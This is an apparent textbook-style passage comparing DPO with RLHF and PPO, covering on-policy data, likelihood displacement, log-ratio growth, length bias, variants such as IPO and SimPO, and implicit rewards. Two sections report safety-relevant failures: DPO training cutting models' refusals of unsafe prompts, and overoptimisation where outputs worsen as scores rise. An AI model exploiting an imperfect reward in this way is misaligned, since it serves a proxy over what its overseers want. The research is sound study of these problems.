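Xu and colleagues use a similar example, in which the reference probability of the third answer is zero, to prove that some policies minimise the DPO loss but could never result from RLHF. A reward model trained on the same pairs may also overrate the third answer, since the pairs don't include it, but in RLHF the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some of these answers too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

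A mismatch between the model and the data also seemed to hurt DPO in a safety experiment with Llama 2 7B. The first SFT model was trained on general instructions, while the preference pairs came from a separate safety dataset. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned this model further on safe answers from that dataset and repeated the DPO training. Helpfulness scores are relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

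| Starting model | Preference training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT | None | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| General SFT | DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| General SFT | PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT with added safe answers | DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| SFT with added safe answers | DPO, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| SFT with added safe answers | Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
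| SFT with added safe answers | PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Fine-tuning the model on safe answers before DPO, which brought it closer to the preference data, raised its share of safe answers by 16 percentage points, although some of this gain may come directly from the fine-tuning. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised the share by another nine points, so the quality of the pairs also mattered.

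Coverage probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note that adding a KL penalty estimated on newly sampled answers to DPO narrows the gap but doesn't close it. They also found a gap in their own experiments, even though the online and offline methods used the same form of regularisation.

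### When newly sampled answers matter

Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by keeping the training method fixed and varying how out of date the samples were.

In some of the tasks, the reward depended only on the length of the answer. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, training on more recent samples reached a higher reward in fewer steps. When the best length was the dataset's average, the age of the samples made little difference. Recent samples helped even more when the researchers also skewed the preference data away from what the reference model usually wrote. The same broad pattern held for PPO and two other methods. Recent samples also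 led to higher rewards in a more realistic test, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model that imitated human preferences.

On-policy data therefore help most when good answers are rare in the reference model's output. This may explain why experiments found such different gaps between DPO and reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on film reviews already writes many positive ones, so fixed pairs should be enough for the sentiment task. Correct solutions to competition programming problems are much rarer. Chat probably falls in between. Tajwar and colleagues point out that preference labels tend to favour longer answers than a reference model usually writes.

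They also found that it helps to lower the probability of bad answers, which both DPO and PPO do. Methods that only raise the probability of good answers changed the model's output more slowly. This benefit is separate from the benefit of using on-policy data, so DPO has one of the two advantages of reinforcement learning.

### Checking an answer can be easier than writing one

It isn't obvious why on-policy data should help. The reward model that scores the on-policy answers is trained on the original preference pairs, so its scores contain no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if the policy and reward model can express the same set of rewards, the policy can represent the optimum, and optimisation is exact. This holds regardless of how many pairs there are or which answers they cover.

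They then built an experiment close to those conditions, using Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts. The DPO model and the reward model started from the same checkpoint, trained on the same preference pairs and had almost the same architecture. For the online version, the SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. They then ran DPO on these pairs with the same hyperparameters and number of steps. Only the data differed, yet the online version did clearly better when GPT-4o judged the summaries. An online round also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, which gives developers a reason to use DPO before reinforcement learning.

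Several possible explanations did not fit the results. Nearly tripling the dataset with new prompts made almost no difference, although it should have helped if the extra samples made optimisation easier. To test whether reward models can make better use of varied data than policies can, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from the SFT model's own summaries. With this dataset, online DPO starting from the SFT model only matched ordinary DPO, but an online round still improved the DPO-tuned model.

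They favour the explanation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model has to learn to check whether a route reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction at every point. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, the same preference pairs could produce a good reward model but a mediocre policy. Reinforcement learning can then use the reward model to find a better policy. This takes more computation but no more labels. In effect, reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. The task that Shi and colleagues constructed, where the reward depends on only a few features, is a mathematical example of the same advantage.

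In the summarisation experiment, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among sampled summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. A much larger reward model did no better than the same-sized one. This would be expected if judging summaries is easier than writing them. But these experiments cover only one task and one family of models, and the argument also depends on how neural networks generalise, which researchers don't fully understand.

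### Online and iterative DPO

Developers can get on-policy data while keeping the DPO loss. In iterative DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model or another judge ranks them. The model then trains on the resulting pairs with DPO and becomes the reference model for the next round. Online DPO works the same way, usually with more frequent sampling, although Swamy and colleagues use the name for a single round.

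Unlike ordinary DPO, both versions need a reward model or some other source of labels, and they have to generate many answers. They still don't need a value network, and developers can generate all the answers for a round before training starts.

The evidence that iterative DPO closes the gap with PPO is mixed. In the chat test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%, with 36% ties. This 8-point lead is smaller than PPO's 12-point lead over ordinary DPO, mostly because there were more ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 56% of comparisons with iterative DPO and 58% with ordinary DPO. In the safety experiment, iterative DPO matched PPO's share of safe answers but was much less helpful, scoring −2.96 for helpfulness against PPO's 4.47.

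Swamy and colleagues compared online DPO only with ordinary DPO, so their results can't show whether PPO would have done better still. Shi and colleagues compared online DPO with RLHF, and which did better depended on whether they limited the policy or the reward model. On-policy data therefore improve DPO in several settings but don't reliably make it as good as reinforcement learning.

### Code and mathematics

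In programming and mathematics, software can often check an answer by running tests or comparing it with a known result. The reward is then nearly exact, and it applies to any answer the model writes, including ones unlike anything in a preference dataset. The published results favour reinforcement learning more clearly here than in chat. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests, with these results:

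| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

The APPS figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, public tests filtered them, and ten of the remaining programs were run on the hidden tests.

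For CodeContests, the ordinary DPO run used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not programs the model had written. After one pass through the data, the model produced many meaningless fragments of code. Its score of zero therefore reflects a collapse during training and is weak evidence of how well a stable DPO run would do.

On APPS, iterative DPO trained the model on its own programs, labelled by the same tests that gave PPO its reward, but the result was still worse than the SFT model. Sampling may be part of the reason, because the model wrote only five programs per problem, and for many problems none was correct. For those problems, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, so the training data were again partly off-policy. PPO didn't always beat the SFT model either. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it solved 29.4% of the introductory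 problems, compared with 30.0% for the SFT model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often using GRPO, has since become a leading way to train models for reasoning. If every answer a model samples for a hard problem is wrong, GRPO gives the model no training signal, because no answer is better than the others.

In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) use a DPO loss to help with this problem. They train a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO on about 46,000 problems with only final answers. They also apply DPO to 128 problems with full worked solutions, treating the solution as the preferred answer and the model's latest attempt as the dispreferred one. The log-ratios add up over very long answers, so they use β between 0.001 and 0.1, mostly below the usual range. They report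 that the combination outperforms GRPO alone on several mathematics benchmarks.

The DPO loss closely resembles reinforcement learning when the model's attempts are newly sampled. Yan and colleagues show that its gradient combines a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning on the worked solution with a simple reinforcement-learning update that gives every attempt a negative reward, even when it is correct. The automatic check only adjusts the strength of the update, through separate values of β for problems where every attempt failed, wrong attempts at problems where another attempt succeeded, and correct attempts. They also tried SPIN, an earlier method that trains only on pairs of worked solutions and model attempts, without GRPO, but left it out of their main comparison because its results were not competitive.

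## What goes wrong in DPO training?

DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Training can also drive log-ratios up without limit, make answers longer, and reduce their quality as the model moves away from its reference. In response, researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the loss. Some drop the reference model, which matters if the log-ratio is later used as a reward.

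### Both answers can become less likely

The worked example of the loss, with β = 0.1, had a margin of 0.5 (tuned model 1 below). A very different pair of log-probabilities gives the same margin:

| | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Log-ratios | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −45 | −48 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Tuned model 1 | −42 | −50 | 3 and −2 | 0.5 |
| Tuned model 2 | −48 | −56 | −3 and −8 | 0.5 |

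Both tuned models therefore have the same loss, even though the preferred answer has become about 20 times more likely in model 1 and about 20 times less likely in model 2. The change hardly matters for a single answer this improbable, but the same update also changes the probabilities of the many answers that resemble it. Since probabilities sum to 1, any probability these answers lose goes to others, and no term in the loss controls which ones.

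In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and test where the probability goes. In their simplest experiment, the model reads a statement and replies with one token to show whether it agrees. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred token and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

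| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

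The shift in the first row is harmless, because "yes" and "Yes" mean the same thing. In the other rows, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier work had attributed displacement to interference between training examples, multi-token answers, or the SFT stage. The first two were absent here, and displacement also occurred without SFT.

They trace the effect to how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the product of that vector with another one, the hidden embedding, which represents the text so far. On a one-token pair, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. When the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred meaning. Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers, where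 a negative first number means disagreement:

| Token | Vector | Score change per step | Probability before | After four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (−1.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0.5, −0.5). Because "No" is the milder disagreement, this difference points toward agreement, and "Yes" gains the most probability. With β = 0.1, the loss still falls from 0.693 to 0.598, because the log-probability of "Never" drops more than that of "No".

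For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and dispreferred answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

One study tested a score for spotting preference pairs that make the preferred answer less probable during DPO training. It trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the subset's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring subsets they gained probability. An earlier proposal, counting the edits that separate the two answers, didn't predict the losses.

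### When safety training reduces refusals

Displacement was most harmful in an experiment on refusals. The researchers took two models that already refused many unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each prompt from each model, and marked refusals as preferred. When both answers were refusals, as they were for over 70% of the prompts, a separate reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The models were trained only to refuse, so the drop wasn't a trade-off with helpfulness.

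A common remedy adds a supervised term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

This version keeps the reference model and prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates further. The filter kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back, so filtering means discarding at least 85% of the data. Training on pairs of two refusals and training on pairs of two harmful answers each caused the drop. This fits the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, where removing pairs of two unsafe answers improved DPO.

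Displacement isn't always a fault. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first. Those answers then resemble samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio over such samples is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive, and any model that moves away from its reference will tend to make the preferred answers less likely. In the paper's summarisation experiments, quality at first rose as the preferred answers lost probability, and fell only later. Lambert writes that the exact effect of displacement in practice isn't well known. The refusal result shows that the effect can be severe when the two answers in most pairs are alike and a third kind of answer is dangerous.

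### Certain preferences push log-ratios without limit

If labellers prefer one answer with probability p, DPO's ideal policy separates the two log-ratios by

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

a relation that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use to study how DPO treats close comparisons. As p approaches 1, Δ grows without limit. Most datasets record a single judgement per pair, so the observed preference rate is 1 even if a larger group of labellers would have split 60 to 40. A larger β slows the growth but sets no endpoint.

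The loss for a separate reward model has the same problem in principle. In RLHF, though, the reward model's training stops at finite scores, and the KL penalty then limits how far those scores move the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the learned reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a remedy. IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that an answer beats one drawn from a fixed policy. This reward can't exceed 1, so the optimal policy can't separate two log-ratios by more than 1/τ, where τ has the role of β. The resulting loss swaps the log-sigmoid for a squared distance from a fixed target:

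$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

IPO keeps the reference model. With only two possible answers, sampled equally often, the two methods aim for these log-ratio gaps:

| Preference rate | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
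| 0.73 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1.00 | No limit | 5.0 |

A test of the three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues, where B is the best answer, used 50 comparisons of A with C and five of each of the other two pairs. DPO lowered the expected reward from 2.00 to about 1.90, and IPO lowered it to 1.97. IPO did less harm because it changed the policy less, but both methods ended up ranking A above B.

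IPO doesn't prevent displacement. Tuned model 2 in the first table has a log-ratio gap of exactly 5, so with τ = 0.1 its IPO loss is zero. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement when they trained with IPO. IPO also sets the same target gap whether an answer is slightly better or far better, which causes other problems. Suppose the data contain A over B and B over C. IPO puts a gap of 5 between each pair, so the gap between A and C is 10. Adding the comparison A over C, which agrees with the other two, shrinks that gap to 6.7. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) criticises IPO for this behaviour, since the extra comparison ought to strengthen the case for A.

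Conservative DPO assumes that a fixed share of the labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, the target preference rate is at most 0.9, which caps the gap at 22 when β = 0.1. Close comparisons also keep the gap small, because a preference rate of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of zero. When Chen and colleagues added near-ties to translation and summarisation data, the tuned models stayed closer to the reference model, but their output was worse at nearly every level of KL divergence. Two variants that explicitly label these pairs as ties avoided this loss of quality.

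### Answers grow longer

Labellers often choose the longer answer, and DPO can amplify this preference because its implicit reward adds up over tokens. If a tuned model makes every token about 2% more likely than the reference does, the log-ratio is about 2 for an answer of 100 tokens and about 6 for one of 300. When preferred answers are usually longer, training can easily widen the margin by making small changes across many tokens.

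Park and colleagues studied the problem in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). According to Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, they found that answers kept growing throughout DPO training, while the win rate stopped improving after a certain point. One way to correct for length is to subtract α for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this penalty adds one term inside the sigmoid:

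$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Delta + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big),$$

where |y| is the number of tokens and Δ is again the difference between the log-ratios. If the preferred answer is longer, part of the margin comes from the length term, and the model has less reason to change. The reference model stays in the loss.

Length-normalised DPO instead divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer, and it also keeps the reference model. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) goes further by removing the reference:

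$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here γ is a target margin. SimPO saves the memory and computation of a second model, but it optimises a different objective from DPO. Suppose that in tuned model 1 the preferred answer has 30 tokens and the dispreferred one 40. Their average log-probabilities per token are −1.40 and −1.25, so the pair is wrongly ordered under SimPO, although it is correctly ordered under both DPO and length-normalised DPO.

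Correcting for length can shorten answers without making them worse. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rewrites the likelihood to separate verbosity from other preferences and reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter. But correcting for length doesn't remove the wider problem of overtraining. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested Park and colleagues' length penalty on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, length-adjusted win rates improved, but quality still fell at high KL divergence. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in a 1-billion-parameter model than in larger ones, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features of the data.

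### Quality falls as the model moves away

In RLHF, optimising too much against a reward model eventually makes answers worse even as their scores rise. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops once the margin reaches a set value. For each they tried seven values of β, and they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

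Win rates rose with KL divergence, reached a peak and then fell. Most runs with a small β did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training moved them away from the reference model and made their summaries worse. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Each win rate rests on 256 prompts, so sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way. But the same rise and fall appeared across many runs, and also with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on dialogue data.

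A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the results well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants a and b, it predicts a win rate of

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

which rises and then falls. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the hump but not this exact formula.

The likely cause is the coverage problem that also separates DPO from reinforcement learning. To isolate this problem, the researchers trained a small network to choose short sequences of actions, using a single preference pair as data. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, and repeated DPO runs produced different final policies.

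The simplest remedies keep the DPO loss and either raise β or stop training early, choosing a checkpoint by judging newly generated answers. The training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward are not useful for choosing a checkpoint, because neither tracked the win rate among models of the same size. IPO's squared term is the best-supported change to the loss. All these options keep the reference model. Adding an explicit KL penalty on newly sampled answers, λ D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), addresses the missing constraint directly but requires generating text during training.

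### Whether the variants beat DPO

Recent comparisons give no variant a consistent lead. The largest controlled one is by Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, who trained DPO and 19 variants of it on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each version had five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. After a correction for making many comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. A smaller set of methods also ran at larger sizes. GSM8K accuracy was:

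| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. SimPO came last at the smaller size and first at the larger, so any general ranking is doubtful.

The study is weaker evidence that the variants are equivalent. With five runs each and a strict threshold, only large differences could count as significant. ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and has no reference model, beat DPO by 4.1 points but missed the threshold. Li also used a single learning rate and a β of 0.1, a value that suits SimPO poorly. At that β, meeting SimPO's target margin of 0.5 would require an average token in the preferred answer to be about 148 times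 as likely as one in the dispreferred answer. SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore reflect the settings more than the loss. The fixed settings also don't show how the variants compare with DPO when both are carefully tuned.

Smaller studies have found mixed results on whether variants of DPO outperform it. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with IPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO (another method without a reference model) on writing Amazon reviews. None was consistently better than DPO, and some were noticeably worse at matching the wording of real reviews. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) adjusted the settings for each method and found that some variants beat DPO on emotional-support dialogue.

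Improving the data may help more reliably than changing the loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) held DPO training fixed and selected pairs from public datasets by quality and reward scores. The resulting mixture outperformed larger individual datasets across several benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues had earlier found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

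### Taking over a finished model

Someone who downloads a DPO-tuned model inherits these problems and usually can't see the training run. Because of displacement, the model may favour answers that were in no preference pair. Testing it only on the pairs won't reveal this, so a new user should sample fresh answers, especially to unsafe prompts, and compare refusal rates with those of the SFT model. A negative log-ratio also doesn't prove that an answer is bad, since good answers can lose probability too.

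Near-certain labels make the size of a log-ratio an unreliable measure of how strongly people prefer a response. A gap of 40 may reflect long training on one-sided labels rather than a strong human preference. This is a problem when a procedure adds the implicit reward to another model's score, because the larger numbers will dominate the sum.

Length bias affects both the model's answers and the log-ratio. A procedure that sums log-ratios over tokens may favour long answers just because they are long. If the developer used length-normalised DPO, the trained reward is the log-ratio per token. If the developer used a length penalty, β times the log-ratio is the reward after the penalty, and adding α|y| recovers the reward before it.

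If a model was tuned with SimPO, ORPO or CPO, a user can still divide its probabilities by those of the SFT model, but the DPO derivation no longer shows that the result is a reward. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability per token, which can be computed from the tuned model alone. The model card should therefore name the loss and the exact reference checkpoint.

Because of overoptimisation, the published checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one, even if its final loss is low or its preference accuracy is high. If the developer released earlier checkpoints, the most direct test is to compare their answers with the published model's on new prompts. Otherwise, the published model can be compared with the SFT model.

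## How good a reward model is a DPO-tuned model?

A DPO-tuned model and its reference model can together score any answer, so every published pair is also a reward model. In theory, the score can express the same preferences as an explicit reward model, which developers train separately to output scores. In tests, it usually ranks answers less accurately than an explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs, especially when the wording differs from the training data.

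### Scoring answers to one prompt

To score an answer, a user runs both models over it and calculates the implicit reward, without generating any text. β is unnecessary for ranking because it scales every score by the same positive amount.

The score leaves out β log Z(x), which varies by prompt. The table shows an invented example with β = 1, where the reference model gives each of the two answers to a prompt a probability of 0.5.

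| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Better | 5 | 0.38 |
| Easy | Worse | 4 | −0.62 |
| Hard | Better | 1 | 0.64 |
| Hard | Worse | −2 | −2.36 |

The better answer to the hard prompt scores higher than the better answer to the easy one, although its true reward is 4 lower. This is because the implicit reward is relative to what the reference model already achieves on each prompt, and the reference model does well on the easy one. A user can therefore use the implicit reward to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but not to filter answers to many prompts with a single cut-off. Scores from explicit reward models aren't guaranteed to be comparable across prompts either, since their loss also compares only answers to the same prompt.

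### What one token's log-ratio means

The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so every token has a log-ratio of its own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what these numbers mean. They treat writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and s′ is the text with that token added. Each token may earn a reward r(s, a), and V\*(s) is the most that any policy can achieve from s onward, counting future reward minus the KL penalty. The value of choosing token a is then Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′). (The paper also counts the reference model's log-probability as part of Q\*. Separating the two makes the formulas easier to read.)

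The closed form from the derivation of DPO now applies to each token:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

In reinforcement learning, Q\* − V\* is the advantage, or how much better a token is than the usual continuation. The value of the usual continuation, V\*, is a soft maximum rather than a plain average. It lies between the average value of the reference model's next tokens and the highest value, and approaches the highest as β shrinks.

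The film example shows the difference. With β = 1 and the whole reward arriving at the last token, the values are:

| Token | Value before | Value after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | 5.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| "Fairly" | 5.1 | 4.9 | −0.2 |
| "good" after "Not" | 5.2 | 2 | −3.2 |
| "bad" after "Not" | 5.2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| "good" after "Fairly" | 4.9 | 5 | 0.1 |
| "dull" after "Fairly" | 4.9 | 1 | −3.9 |

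When the reference model finishes the answer, answers that start with "Not" get an average reward of 3.8, and those that start with "Fairly" get 4.6. But the log-ratio is higher for "Not", because the optimal policy follows it with "bad" 98% of the time. A token's log-ratio therefore reflects its value when the tuned model, not the reference model, writes the rest.

Adding the log-ratios for "Not bad" gives (5.2 − 5.1) + (6 − 5.2) = 6 − 5.1 = 0.9. The value after "Not", 5.2, is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Over an answer of any length, the intermediate values cancel in the same way, leaving the total reward minus the value at the prompt. That value is β log Z(x), the constant that DPO drops. For an unfinished answer, the sum also includes the value of the current text, so it estimates how well the answer can still turn out, which makes token log-ratios attractive for steering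 decoding.

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to each answer's total reward, with early and late rewards counting equally. It also assumes that both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end, where no further reward can follow, and that the reference model gives every token a probability above zero.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the tuned model is the optimal policy for the reward people have in mind. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, so interpreting the tuned model's token scores as advantages doesn't show that training found the right reward. The DPO loss depends only on each answer's total reward, and with limited data, many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit equally well.

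### Finding the token that is wrong

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment means working out which decisions caused a good or bad result. Suppose a timetable in the prompt lists a nine o'clock train from platform two, and an answer gives the wrong platform. The log-ratios in this example are invented.

| The | train | leaves | at | nine | from | platform | four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
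| 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −2.6 |

The total is −2.0, which gives an implicit reward of −0.2 with β = 0.1. If the last word were "two", with a log-ratio of 0.4, the total would be 1.0. The log-ratios show where the mistake is, even though labellers only compared whole answers. DPO can learn this from many pairs because ordinary words appear in both preferred and dispreferred answers, so their updates largely cancel, while mistakes appear mostly in dispreferred answers.

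Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The log-ratios fell at both errors and barely changed elsewhere. They fell at the second error even though the preceding text already contained the first. This evidence is qualitative and comes from hand-picked examples, and the researchers call for larger studies.

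### Benchmark results

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, built the first general benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a model earns a point by scoring the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. They scored DPO-tuned models by their log-ratios, wherever the reference model was available. Some results from 2024, in per cent, were:

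| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B (explicit) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| FsfairX 8B (explicit) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| Tülu 2 70B (DPO) | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Tülu 2 7B (DPO) | 71.7 | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 47.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat (DPO) | 68.7 | 53.6 | 69.1 | 74.8 | 90.4 | 42.9 |

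The Tülu models matched the explicit reward models on easy chat pairs but scored near chance on the older test sets, which come from earlier preference datasets. Training on data from the same sources helped some explicit reward models on these sets. The Starling models had no such training, but the 34-billion-parameter one still scored 71.4%. The Qwen model scored near chance on easy chat but did well on reasoning.

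These models differ in much more than the type of reward. For example, both explicit models in the table start from Llama 3, while the Tülu models start from the older Llama 2.

*RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, also found a gap. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B DPO, a successor based on Llama 3.1, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.7% for an explicit reward model of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1, and 70.0% for a newer one based on Qwen 3. At picking the best of several answers, the three scored 31.1%, 42.1% and 49.2%. The models were again trained on different data. The benchmark also sums log-ratios without dividing by answer length, which would be the wrong score for a model trained with length-normalised DPO.

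Accuracy on such benchmarks matters more for some uses than for others. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by offering four answers per prompt, so guessing scores 25% on most of it. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

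The link was much weaker for PPO. In tests with 17 explicit reward models, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but all the decent reward models produced similar policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Low accuracy is therefore a clearer reason to avoid an implicit reward in best-of-N than in further training.

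### Two reward models from the same data

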